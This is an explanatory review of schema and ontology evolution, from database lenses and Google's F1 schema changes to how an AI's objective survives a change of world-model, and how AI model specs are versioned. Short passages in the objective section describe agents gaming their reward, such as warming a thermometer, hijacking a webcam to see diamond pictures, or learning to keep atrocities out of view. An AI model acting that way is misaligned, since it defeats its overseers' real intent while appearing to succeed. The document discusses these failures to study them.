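The put function also has to work out which edited entry belongs to which old record. In *Symmetric Edit Lenses*, Wagner (2014) gives the example of a school secretary who sees a list of teachers without their salaries. "Mary Jones" becomes "Mary Smith" on the secretary's list. If she changed her name when she married, she should keep her salary, but if she retired and the school hired a Mary Smith, the new teacher needs her own salary. The edited list is the same in both cases, just as two versions of an ontology may not show whether an editor renamed a class or replaced it. Wagner therefore developed lenses that translate descriptions of edits, such as "rename this teacher", instead of whole lists, so they work only if the software records what the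 secretary did.

### When each side has something the other lacks

In the lenses described so far, the simplified version contains nothing that the full data lack. Two versions in real use often each have something of their own. One of Wagner's examples has two lists of composers, one with their dates and the other with their countries. A symmetric lens connects them through a complement, a separate store for whatever only one side has. If X and Y are the sets of possible left-hand and right-hand lists and C is the set of possible complements, the functions are

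putr: X × C → Y × C

putl: Y × C → X × C.

A symmetric lens can synchronise two lists of composers, one with dates and the other with countries. Both lists begin with Schubert and a misspelt "Shumann". When someone adds Monteverdi, 1567–1643, to the list with dates, the lens copies his name to the other list, marks his country as unknown and saves his dates in the complement, which stores the data that the lists don't share. Someone using the other list then enters Italy as his country and corrects the spelling of Schumann. The lens copies the correction back to the first list and takes all three composers' dates from the complement. Like an ordinary lens, a symmetric lens has round-trip laws. After it carries an edit from one list to the other, sending the result straight back must change neither the edited list nor the complement.

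Hofmann, Pierce and Wagner introduced this design in *Symmetric lenses* (2011). Earlier symmetric designs could not be chained, because translating from version 1 to version 3 required the contents of version 2, which might not exist anywhere. Complements let developers chain lenses, but *Synthesizing Symmetric Lenses* (2018) points out that somebody then has to store and manage the complements. It proposes a restricted kind of symmetric lens that needs only the most recent copy of each side.

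### InVerDa and three versions of a task list

Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues (2017), in *Living in Parallel Realities*, applied these ideas to whole databases. Their program, InVerDa, lets several schema versions share one set of stored data, and people can read and write through any of them. In their example, a task manager comes to have three versions:

- TasKy has a single table, `Task(author, task, prio)`, in which priority 1 is the most urgent.
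- Do!, a phone app, has a table `Todo(author, task)` that contains only tasks of priority 1.
- TasKy2 keeps tasks and authors in separate tables and links them.

The developer describes each new version with a few schema modification operators. The operators for Do! select the tasks with priority 1 and then drop the priority column. InVerDa generates the views that Do! reads from. It also generates triggers, which are small programs that run whenever somebody changes a row and pass the change on to the stored tables.

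When somebody adds a task on the phone, TasKy needs a priority for it, but the phone app doesn't have one. InVerDa therefore requires every dropped column to come with a function that calculates the missing value for new rows. Here the function always returns 1, which is correct because Do! lists only urgent tasks. But if an administrator drops the clearance column from a table of bridges, no function can calculate a new bridge's clearance from its name.

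InVerDa uses auxiliary tables to keep what the stored version can't express. Suppose the database stores a table of bridges, R, and a newer version, R′, adds a clearance. Let p be a row's identifier and A its other values. InVerDa puts the clearances in an auxiliary table B and builds the new version by two rules:

R(p, A) ∧ B(p, b) → R′(p, A, b)

R(p, A) ∧ ¬∃b B(p, b) → R′(p, A, f(p, A)).

The auxiliary table B serves as a complement. If B has a clearance for the bridge, the new version shows it. Otherwise the version shows a default, which the developer's function f calculates. An inspector who enters 2.3 for the Torensluis will see 2.3 the next time, even though the old table still has no clearance column.

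Herrmann and colleagues proved that their operators, alone or chained, obey the round-trip laws whichever version the database stores. People can therefore always read back what they wrote in their own version, though people using another version may not see all of it. Suppose a fourth version has one table for urgent tasks and another for Ann's tasks, so an urgent task of Ann's appears in both, and somebody rewords it in only one. TasKy can store only one wording per task, so InVerDa shows the copy from the table that the developer listed first and keeps the other in an auxiliary table for the fourth version.

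Developers also have to decide what to do with a row that doesn't fit the version it was added to. *Toward Co-existing Database Schemas based on Bidirectional Transformation* (Tanaka, Tran and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a new version selects only rows with a value above 4, and somebody adds a row with the value 3. An ordinary lens would have to reject the row, because it would vanish at the next reading. InVerDa's rules put it in the shared table and mark it so that the new version still shows it. Tanaka and colleagues instead keep it in an auxiliary table, where users of the old version never see it. Both approaches obey the laws, so a developer has to choose based on what the old version's users need.

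In a comparison by Herrmann and colleagues, InVerDa needed far less code than SQL, the standard database language. Adding TasKy2 beside TasKy took 3 lines instead of 359, and moving the stored data to the TasKy2 structure took 1 line instead of 182. Lines are a rough measure, but the SQL was also 62 times as long in characters for the first task and more than 200 times as long for the second. The comparison is not independent, since Herrmann and colleagues wrote both the InVerDa code and the SQL.

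The generated code was at most about 4% slower than the handwritten code in a test with 100,000 tasks. The choice of stored version mattered more, since reading through the stored version was up to twice as fast as reading through the other. Once most people have moved to TasKy2, an administrator can therefore enter `MATERIALIZE 'TasKy2';` and InVerDa will move the data while keeping every version available. The difference in reading speed grows with the number of steps between versions. Herrmann and colleagues also rebuilt the 171 versions of MediaWiki's schema so that data written in any of them appeared in all the others. In that test, the choice of stored version changed reading times by up to a factor of about 100.

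Users of an InVerDa database never have to upgrade, but they must all go through that one database, whose administrator controls the translation. Tanaka and colleagues also criticise InVerDa for requiring a primary key in every table and for making developers build each change from a fixed set of operators. In their own method, a developer writes the backward translation directly and a program derives the rest. In their preliminary report, they demonstrate this only for selecting rows.

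### Cambria and documents without a central server

When people share a document directly between their own computers, there may be no central database to translate between versions. Suppose a new version of an app renames the field "authors" to "contributors". When it opens a document, it moves the names to the new field and deletes the old one. Then somebody with an old copy of the app writes to "authors" again. The next time the new app opens the document, it repeats the move and overwrites whatever people had added under "contributors".

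In 2020, the research lab Ink & Switch built Cambria, a library of lenses for such documents, according to the lab's retrospective *Tenfold*. Its essay *Project Cambria* describes testing the library on a task-tracking app. The document keeps every edit in its original form, labelled with the version used to make it, and each person's app translates the edits when it reads them. The document also stores the lenses, so an old app can translate edits from a version released years later. Ink & Switch first tried translating each edit into every known version as soon as it was made, but this didn't work well for versions released afterwards.

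Some changes have no good translation. The first version of the app allowed one person per task, and a later one allowed several. If Alice, Bob and Charlie share a task, the old version shows only Alice. Suppose a user of the old version removes her. If the lens clears the whole list, the user has also removed Bob and Charlie without seeing their names. If it removes only Alice, Bob's name appears in the box the user just emptied. In Cambria, the old version instead showed nobody while the new one still listed Bob and Charlie, and if the user then assigned Eve, she replaced Bob. Ink & Switch call this implementation defective. They conclude that when translations become too confusing, everyone working on the document may have to upgrade.

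A lens can also translate an edit into the wrong change. GitHub stores a login name, an account number and a picture for the user assigned to an issue. Another app might keep only the name, and someone using that app might change the name to reassign the issue to a colleague. The lens would then translate the edit back to GitHub by renaming the first person's account instead of reassigning the issue. Ink & Switch say that software outside the lens has to handle such cases.

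Like InVerDa, Cambria limits developers to the translations that its operators can express. The developer of the Tubs Project, which synchronises different issue trackers, abandoned Cambria partly because he couldn't find a way to convert a number to a string. Cambria needs no central authority, but every participant must run software that uses it, including those who never upgrade, because an app released without Cambria can't read the lenses.

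### How F1 changed its schema in steps

Google's F1 database, which held the data for its advertising business AdWords, ran on hundreds of servers around the world. They all read and changed the same stored data, but each had its own copy of the schema. Rae, Rollins and colleagues explain in *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* that Google had no reliable list of running servers, so it couldn't switch them all to a new schema at once. It also couldn't shut the database down for the change, because that would have cost advertising revenue.

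Suppose a new schema adds an index, a separate list that helps the database find rows without searching the whole table. Server 2 has loaded the new schema and server 1 hasn't. The data can then go wrong in two steps:

1. Somebody inserts a row through server 2, which also adds an entry to the index.
2. Somebody deletes the row through server 1. Its schema has no index, so it leaves the entry behind.

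A query that reads only the index will now return a row that no longer exists. If somebody instead inserts a row through server 1, the index gets no entry, and a query that relies on the index will miss the row. Upgrading server 1 afterwards repairs neither error.

Rae and colleagues prevent both by taking the index through two intermediate states:

| State of the index | When somebody inserts a row | When somebody deletes a row | Can queries use the index? |
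|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Server adds no entry | Server leaves any entry behind | No |
| Delete-only | Server adds no entry | Server removes the entry | No |
| Write-only | Server adds an entry | Server removes the entry | No |
| Public | Server adds an entry | Server removes the entry | Yes |

While some servers are at absent and others at delete-only, no server adds entries, so a deleted row cannot leave one behind. In the next step, servers that reach write-only start adding entries, which the delete-only servers already remove correctly. Some rows still lack an entry, but this does no harm because no query uses the index yet. Once every server has reached write-only, a background program adds the missing entries (backfilling). Servers start moving to public only after this is done. The index is then complete, and the servers still at write-only keep it complete.

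This works only if no server is more than one version behind. If one server were in the absent state while another was in write-only, the first could leave behind an entry that the second had added, as in the original error. If one were in delete-only while another was in public, somebody could insert a row through the first and then fail to find it through the second. To remove an index, the database goes through the states in reverse order. An optional column needs only the delete-only state between absent and public, because a row without a value in that column is still valid.

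Google enforced the limit with leases. Each server had to reread the schema from a shared location every few minutes, and a server that couldn't do so shut itself down. Administrators published at most one new schema per lease period. A slow write could otherwise finish after its schema expired, so each write carried a deadline, and the storage system refused writes that missed it. Rae and colleagues proved the method correct and found two subtle bugs in the production system while working on the proof.

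A typical change that involved no backfilling took 10 to 20 minutes. Over about ten weeks and 19 schema changes, the median write took 179 milliseconds during a change and 107 at other times, an increase of 67%. The median query slowed by only 3.5%. For large tables, the wait for backfilling may matter more. *SLSM* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that later distributed databases follow F1's approach, which makes developers wait for the data to move before they can use a new schema. The paper's alternative makes the new schema available at once and moves old rows when a query first needs them. In its basic form, this at least doubles the time such a query takes, so the paper adds optimisations to reduce the delay.

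F1's method protects the stored data from servers with different schemas. It doesn't rewrite queries, so a program that reads a dropped column will still fail. People who maintain such programs have to stage their own changes.

### Expand, then contract

Software teams often do this by a practice called expand and contract. They first add the new structure beside the old one, and remove the old one only when no program uses it. Ink & Switch note how many articles by developers explain the right order of steps just for renaming a column. For the Amsterdam engineer who wants to rename "canal" to "waterway", the steps could be:

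1. Add an empty column "waterway" and keep "canal".
2. Release a version of the program that writes every value to both columns and still reads "canal".
3. When no earlier version is running, copy the existing values into "waterway".
4. Release a version that reads "waterway" but still writes both.
5. When no program reads "canal" any more, release a version that doesn't use it.
6. When no program writes to "canal" either, drop the column.

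In steps 2 and 3 the new column is effectively write-only, and step 3 backfills it. The engineer doesn't need a delete-only state, because deleting a row in an ordinary database deletes the values in all its columns. F1 needed that state even for columns because it stored each value separately.

The order matters for the same reason as in F1. If the engineer copied the values while an old version of the program was still running, it could add a bridge with a value only under "canal", and the new version would later show a blank. Renaming one column therefore takes three releases of the program, and for a while the database holds the same information twice. But the engineer can go back to the previous release at every step except the last ones.

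Many databases automate something similar for a whole table. According to Zeng and colleagues, the database copies the table in the background to a hidden table with the new structure, repeats every new edit there, and then briefly locks the original while it swaps the names. The programs that use the table still have to be changed separately.

Expand and contract works only if someone can confirm that no old program is still running. In F1, any server that fell behind shut itself down. A company can check which versions of its own programs it has installed, but the publisher of an ontology or a public programming interface can't check what unknown users are running. It may therefore have to keep the old structure indefinitely or translate for those who still use it. When a customer's program sends the payments company Stripe a request in an old format, Stripe converts it to the current format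 and converts the response back. This lets customers put off upgrading, but according to Ink & Switch, Stripe's developers have to write and test each translation by hand.

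## What happens to an objective when the world-model beneath it is replaced?

Stripe's developers can translate an old request because they know both formats. When an AI system replaces its world-model, there may be nobody who knows how the terms of its objective correspond to the new model. Its programmers wrote the objective in terms they understood, but the system learned the new model from experience.

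De Blanc stated this problem for an agent whose objective is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. Let O₀ be the set of states in the agent's old model and O₁ the set of states in its new one. The programmers have written

U: O₀ → ℝ.

The agent now believes the world is in some state of O₁, and U is not defined for those states. It can predict the results of its actions better than before, but it can't rank them.

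In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers define the utility function in terms of that movement. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region's temperature hasn't changed, but the utility function has lost its inputs, so the agent has to settle what it is aiming for before it can plan.

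### Objectives defined on sensory input

One way to avoid this problem is to define the objective in terms of what the agent senses, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel, whatever it believes about the world that produces them.

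De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. If its reward depends on a thermometer, it could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. In a similar example from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained open problems in AI, an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds can arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it pictures, without making any diamonds.

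### Translating the objective through a map

De Blanc's own method keeps U as it is and translates the states instead. A translation map φ takes each new state y to a probability distribution over the old states x. The agent can then value the new state at

U′(y) = Σ φ(x | y) U(x), summed over all old states x.

Someone who writes a database view knows what the new columns contain, but this agent has to work out φ by comparing how the two models behave.

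The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of sensory signals. For each action a, a matrix Tᵃ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. A good map should let either model simulate the other:

1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old one.
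2. Use the old model to predict what action a will do.
3. Translate the prediction back.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

Step 3 needs a second map, from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so call it ψ. The agent chooses φ and ψ together to minimise

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The terms with T compare predictions about states, and the terms with A compare predictions about signals. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each signal term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows his description in words.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

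D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

D is zero if p and q are identical, and large if q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between their corresponding columns.

Early readers raised doubts in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Another thought it much too early to look for specific algorithms when so many philosophical questions were open. De Blanc had conceded most of this in the paper, where he calls the method ad hoc, says it would take too much computation for large models, and hopes others will find better methods.

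### The corridor that turned out to be longer

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its objective is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

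De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

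Each column shows how to translate one new place. The new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle place corresponds about equally to old places 2 and 3. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

With a slightly richer objective, replacing the world-model can change what the agent does. Suppose the old places were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and each step subtracts 0.7 points for energy. In the old corridor, an agent at the left end gains 0.3 by every step and walks all the way. The map above gives the new places values of 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4, so the two middle steps add only about half a point each before energy is subtracted. The agent now does best to stop at place 2, with a net gain of 0.3, because going on to the right end would leave it with 0.2. If the map had spread the same three points evenly over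 the four steps, each step would still have been worth taking. The agent's behavior changed because the program split one place between two others, although nobody had decided that the middle of the corridor should matter less.

The two maps also don't fully undo each other. Going from the old model to the new one and back returns each middle place to itself with a probability of about 0.85. In the other direction, the new model's middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always ends up as one of its neighbours. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, which overstates how well the second one works.

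A more serious limitation follows from de Blanc's requirement that the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose an agent has a button that switches a lamp in another building on or off, but it receives no signal from the lamp. Its objective is to keep the lamp on. In both the old and new models, the states "on" and "off" behave identically, because a press leads from either one to the other and the agent senses the same thing in both. A map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, so the agent could end up keeping the lamp off. De Blanc rejected reward signals because people care about things beyond the agent's senses, but his method of scoring maps may fail to distinguish between different states of those things. An agent that searches hard for states that score highly under the translated objective will also tend to seek out any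 errors in the map.

### An agent that never leaves its first ontology

De Blanc's agent drops one model and adopts another. One objection is that a standard Bayesian agent would never do this. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can consider, and evidence only changes those probabilities. If the programmers wrote the prior and the utility function U in the same vocabulary, U has a value under every hypothesis. When the world doesn't fit that vocabulary, the agent either becomes more and more confused or finds some awkward way to explain its observations in the old terms. The objective still applies, but it may no longer refer to anything the programmers had in mind.

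Arbital describes what happens when an agent called AIXI-atomic discovers quantum physics. Its task is to make as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, but it considers only universes made of classical atoms, as a physicist might have pictured them in 1900. Every hypothesis therefore lists atoms and their bonds, and the utility function can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours.

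The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that carbon atoms have nuclei and electrons, because none of its hypotheses contains such things. The simplest hypothesis left is that the universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, built from those atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what reaches the agent's webcam. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the supposed computer. Arbital doesn't predict how the agent would behave.

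An agent with this prior acts exactly like one that believes in quarks but is indifferent to everything made from them. If P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, the agent compares actions a by the sum

Σ P(h) U(h, a).

A quark universe cannot affect the agent's choice if it has zero probability or if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. In the first case it adds nothing to this sum, and in the second it adds the same amount for every action.

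The objection is correct about the mathematics, but it doesn't help the programmers. Their utility function is always defined, but it no longer refers to the diamonds they wanted.

### Finding diamonds in an unknown model

Arbital uses the term ontology identification for the general task of getting an agent to keep pursuing the same things in the world while its way of representing them changes. Programmers may fail at this because they don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since physics could still find something beneath quarks. They may also know what diamonds consist of but be unable to find them in the agent's model. For instance, AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory input. One of these programs may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for locating the atoms in the program.

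Changes in representation are likely to cause trouble first. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

Even if the agent finds a plausible new definition, such as that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The old model had no neutrons, so the old definition neither includes carbon-14 nor excludes it. Carbon-14 is also radioactive, which may matter to someone who wants to wear the diamonds but not to someone who wants them for drill bits. The old category has split, like "contusion, scrotum or testis". Arbital compares the decision to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person.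 Even if biologists established every fact about chimpanzees' brains, people would still have to decide how much the differences from human brains matter.

The agent could ask its programmers such questions, but it would have to be able to find the programmers first. If its old model defined programmers as certain arrangements of carbon atoms, the new model may not seem to contain any programmers.

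Arbital's suggestions all start by restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that people can search, such as one that represents causes explicitly. A program could then look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for things each bonded to four similar things, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. Neither search settles the case of carbon-14, so Arbital still suggests having the agent ask about ambiguous matches.

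A commenter on the article thinks that the diamond example creates much of the difficulty. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, an approach nobody expects to work for a realistic objective. If an agent instead learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, it could use the same ability to recognise programmers under a new physical theory. This is a good reply to worries about hand-written definitions, but it depends on what the agent learned in the first place. An agent learns nothing about carbon-14 from examples of ordinary diamonds, and one that has learned to recognise pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds themselves will carry that mistake into every later model. The commenter accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem, and objects mainly to this way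 of describing it.

### Values that depend on things nobody observes

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* moves the difficulty from a single agent to a person and an AI that is trying to help. What people value depends mostly on latent variables, things that a model infers and does not observe directly. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and may never find out. Let H be this person's world-model and X the latent variables in it. The person prefers the action a with the highest value of

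E_H[u(X) | a],

which is the expected utility according to H. Suppose the AI has a better model, M. If it calculates with H, it repeats the person's mistakes about the world. If it calculates with M, the variables X may not exist there, and u has no inputs.

Wentworth argues that it isn't enough for an AI to satisfy people's own estimates of how well things are going. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to any world whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice the killings in worlds where no reporter found the graves. The AI therefore learns that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they would have to predict the results, and their world-model can't represent some actions. A premodern thinker, for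 example, could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

People therefore want things to actually be good, not only to look good to them. But this becomes puzzling if the thing they care about doesn't exist. In Wentworth's example, somebody values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts.

Other concepts, such as "tree", transfer well. Examining one tree tells you a good deal about the next, so someone with a quite different world-model would also have a reason to notice the pattern. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine whether a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world or in another model, and if so, to what. It is harder than de Blanc's version in one respect, because de Blanc's agent has both models as matrices, whereas an AI would have to infer a person's world-model mostly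 from what the person does.

Ontology editors can retire the term "phlogiston" and leave the old records unchanged. An AI with an objective about ghosts still has to choose what to do when its new world-model contains no ghosts, even if it chooses to stop. Suppose a man leaves out food for the ghosts of his grandparents and then learns that there are no ghosts. He might stop, or he might continue in their memory. The right choice depends on why he left out the food, which can't be learned by comparing his old and new models of the world.

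### When new possibilities join the old ones

Decision theorists have studied a milder change, in which the agent keeps its old possibilities and becomes aware of more. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this, because it can only change the probabilities of possibilities the agent already considers. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus. Before he sailed, he could weigh reaching India, turning back or losing his ships, but not discovering a new continent.

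In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available action would have. With two actions and two consequences there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. If it discovers a third action instead, there are 2³ = 8, and each old state divides into two. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will keep the relative probabilities of the old states. If P is the old distribution and P⁺ the new one, then for any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible,

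P(s) / P(t) = P⁺(s) / P⁺(t).

If the old states have divided, the rule applies to the groups of new states that replace them.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the rule with a weather forecast. Someone assigns a probability of 0.4 to a cold and rainy day and 0.1 to a cold and snowy one, then realises that the day might be misty instead. Whatever probability mist receives, rain must remain four times as likely as snow. If mist gets 0.2, the other probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.32 for rain and 0.08 for snow. The rule doesn't determine how much probability mist should get. Karni and Vierø reply that this is no worse than ordinary Bayesianism, which doesn't determine the prior.

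The agent's objective also survives in their model, because one axiom requires the agent to rank gambles over the old consequences as it did before. The old utilities therefore carry over, and only the new consequence needs a value. If C is the old set of consequences and C′ the new one, the axiom covers gambles over C ∩ C′, the consequences that appear in both. The axiom is reasonable for Columbus, who still knew what it would mean to lose a ship. For the agent that had to control the temperature, the old consequences were arrangements of atoms. If its new model contains none of them, C ∩ C′ is empty and the axiom carries no utilities over.

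#### Bob, the other tenant and the coin

Mahtani argues that the rule about probabilities fails even in simple cases. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "the singer is a tenant" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. "The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" were equally likely before, so the rule requires them to stay equally likely, which leaves the other tenant with zero probability of being the singer.

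Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, restrict the rule to pairs of propositions between which the new possibility doesn't discriminate. The restriction gives a sensible answer here, though they did not design it for cases like this. The landlord and Bob must stay equally likely because the new possibility excludes both, but "a tenant" may become more likely. The probabilities could be 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

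Mahtani then changes the story to the toss of a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and the lion each have a probability of 0.5. Now you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The logical structure is the same as before, with heads in the landlord's place and the lion in Bob's, so the restricted rule permits 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5.

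| | The singer | The coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| New possibility | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Should stay equally likely | Landlord and Bob | Heads and tails |
| Should become less likely | Landlord and Bob | Only the lion |

Since the two cases have the same form, no rule based only on form can get both right. Mahtani concludes that a theory has to account for the attitudes people were already disposed to take towards possibilities they hadn't thought of. For example, you were already disposed to treat any picture on the tails side as tails.

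An objective can depend on the same distinction. Suppose the landlord tells a household robot to keep the water hot for the tenant, when both believe Bob is the only tenant. If a second tenant turns up, the robot has to know whether the instruction was about Bob or about whoever rents a room. Both readings picked out the same person in the robot's old model, so that model doesn't distinguish between them.

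Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's cases to show that the agent must first revise its set of possibilities, and only then can a rule such as Karni and Vierø's assign probabilities to them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original model by allowing a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones.

#### Should the old ratios be trusted?

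It is also unclear why an agent should keep its old probability ratios after learning that it had overlooked something. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that a little doubt about the prior can upset them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in one probability distribution and 10% confident in a rival, and always acts on the most likely one. It then becomes aware of a new event. Karni and Vierø's rule allows many extensions of each distribution, so the agent might split its 90% among ten extensions of the favourite, at 9% each, and keep a single extension of the rival at 10%. The rival's extension is now the most likely, so the agent switches to it. An agent that averaged over all the distributions would not switch in this way. Schipper still expects the rule to become more widely used in economics, but thinks it suits minor discoveries better than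 ones that transform a person's outlook.

Steele and Stefánsson make a deeper objection. Their example is a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening, in either French or German, and you consider German twice as likely. By Karni and Vierø's rule, German should stay twice as likely when you realise that the language might be easy or difficult. That seems right. But suppose you realise instead that the cinema may have chosen the film for the local school, which teaches only French. If you give this a probability of ¼, and keep your old ratio for the remaining ¾, the probability of a French film is

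¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½.

The two languages are now equally likely, although you have only thought of a new possibility and learned nothing about tonight's film. Because a new possibility can change how the old ones bear on one another, Steele and Stefánsson deny that there is any general way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. They describe growing awareness as replacing the whole space of possibilities with a new one. On this view, even the cinema-goer faces a small version of de Blanc's problem and has to work out which of the new propositions correspond to the old ones.

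De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the opposite view, that the agent only learns to draw finer distinctions among the possibilities it already had, and that orthodox Bayesianism can handle this. This view fits the cinema example naturally, since "a French film" divides into films for the school and other films. The change from classical to quantum physics is harder to describe this way. A classical state gives every atom an exact position and speed, and no quantum state does that, so the new states are not subdivisions of the old ones.

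## Which maintenance practices could protect an objective that people write and revise?

De Blanc's agent has to carry a fixed utility function into a new world-model by itself. People who write an objective as a text can revise it as they learn more. Their job is closer to an ontology editor's, because other people and programs already rely on the old wording. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave. Both documents combine goals with rules, priorities and examples, so neither is a utility function. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

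### How OpenAI and Anthropic version their texts

OpenAI handles releases of its Model Spec much as the OBO Foundry asks ontology maintainers to handle theirs. The 27 October 2025 version, cited here as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has its own dated web address, and a general address leads to the latest version. OpenAI keeps an archive of every release since the second, published on 12 February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* permits developers and researchers to adapt the text for their own work.

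OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the changes up to August 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October release:

| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Renamed the top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and put it above "System"; added principles for agents that act in the world |
| 27 October 2025 | Extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania; added a section on users' ties to the wider world |
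| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before they answer; added a section on capabilities and limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised the text around five values; retired much of the detailed style guidance |

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

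The release notes are incomplete, since several entries end by mentioning other small changes without listing them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, therefore worked from a comparison of the October text with the previous version. He found many passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded piecemeal, and a change of emphasis in the root level's purpose. Readers need such a comparison in addition to the release notes, as they do with Brick Schema's change logs.

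The PDF of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is dated "January 2026". On the constitution's web page, Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Revising the constitution can therefore require changes to that guidance and training, just as retiring an ontology term requires changes to the axioms that mention it.

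### Fixed meanings

Under the rule of concept permanence, OpenAI could reword a principle but would have to give it a new name if the change altered what the principle required. The rule works only if each principle has a stable identifier and a definition that specifies what it covers.

Some of the Model Spec's technical terms come close to following the rule that a new meaning gets a new name. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". If both names cover the same models, only the label has changed. The September 2025 revision also changed meanings. "Platform" and "System" instructions used to have equal authority, but OpenAI raised platform instructions above system instructions and renamed them "Root", which follows the rule. "System" kept its old name, even though system-level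 instructions now give way to root-level ones. Someone who finds "system level" in a note from August 2025 has to know that it then meant the joint highest level.

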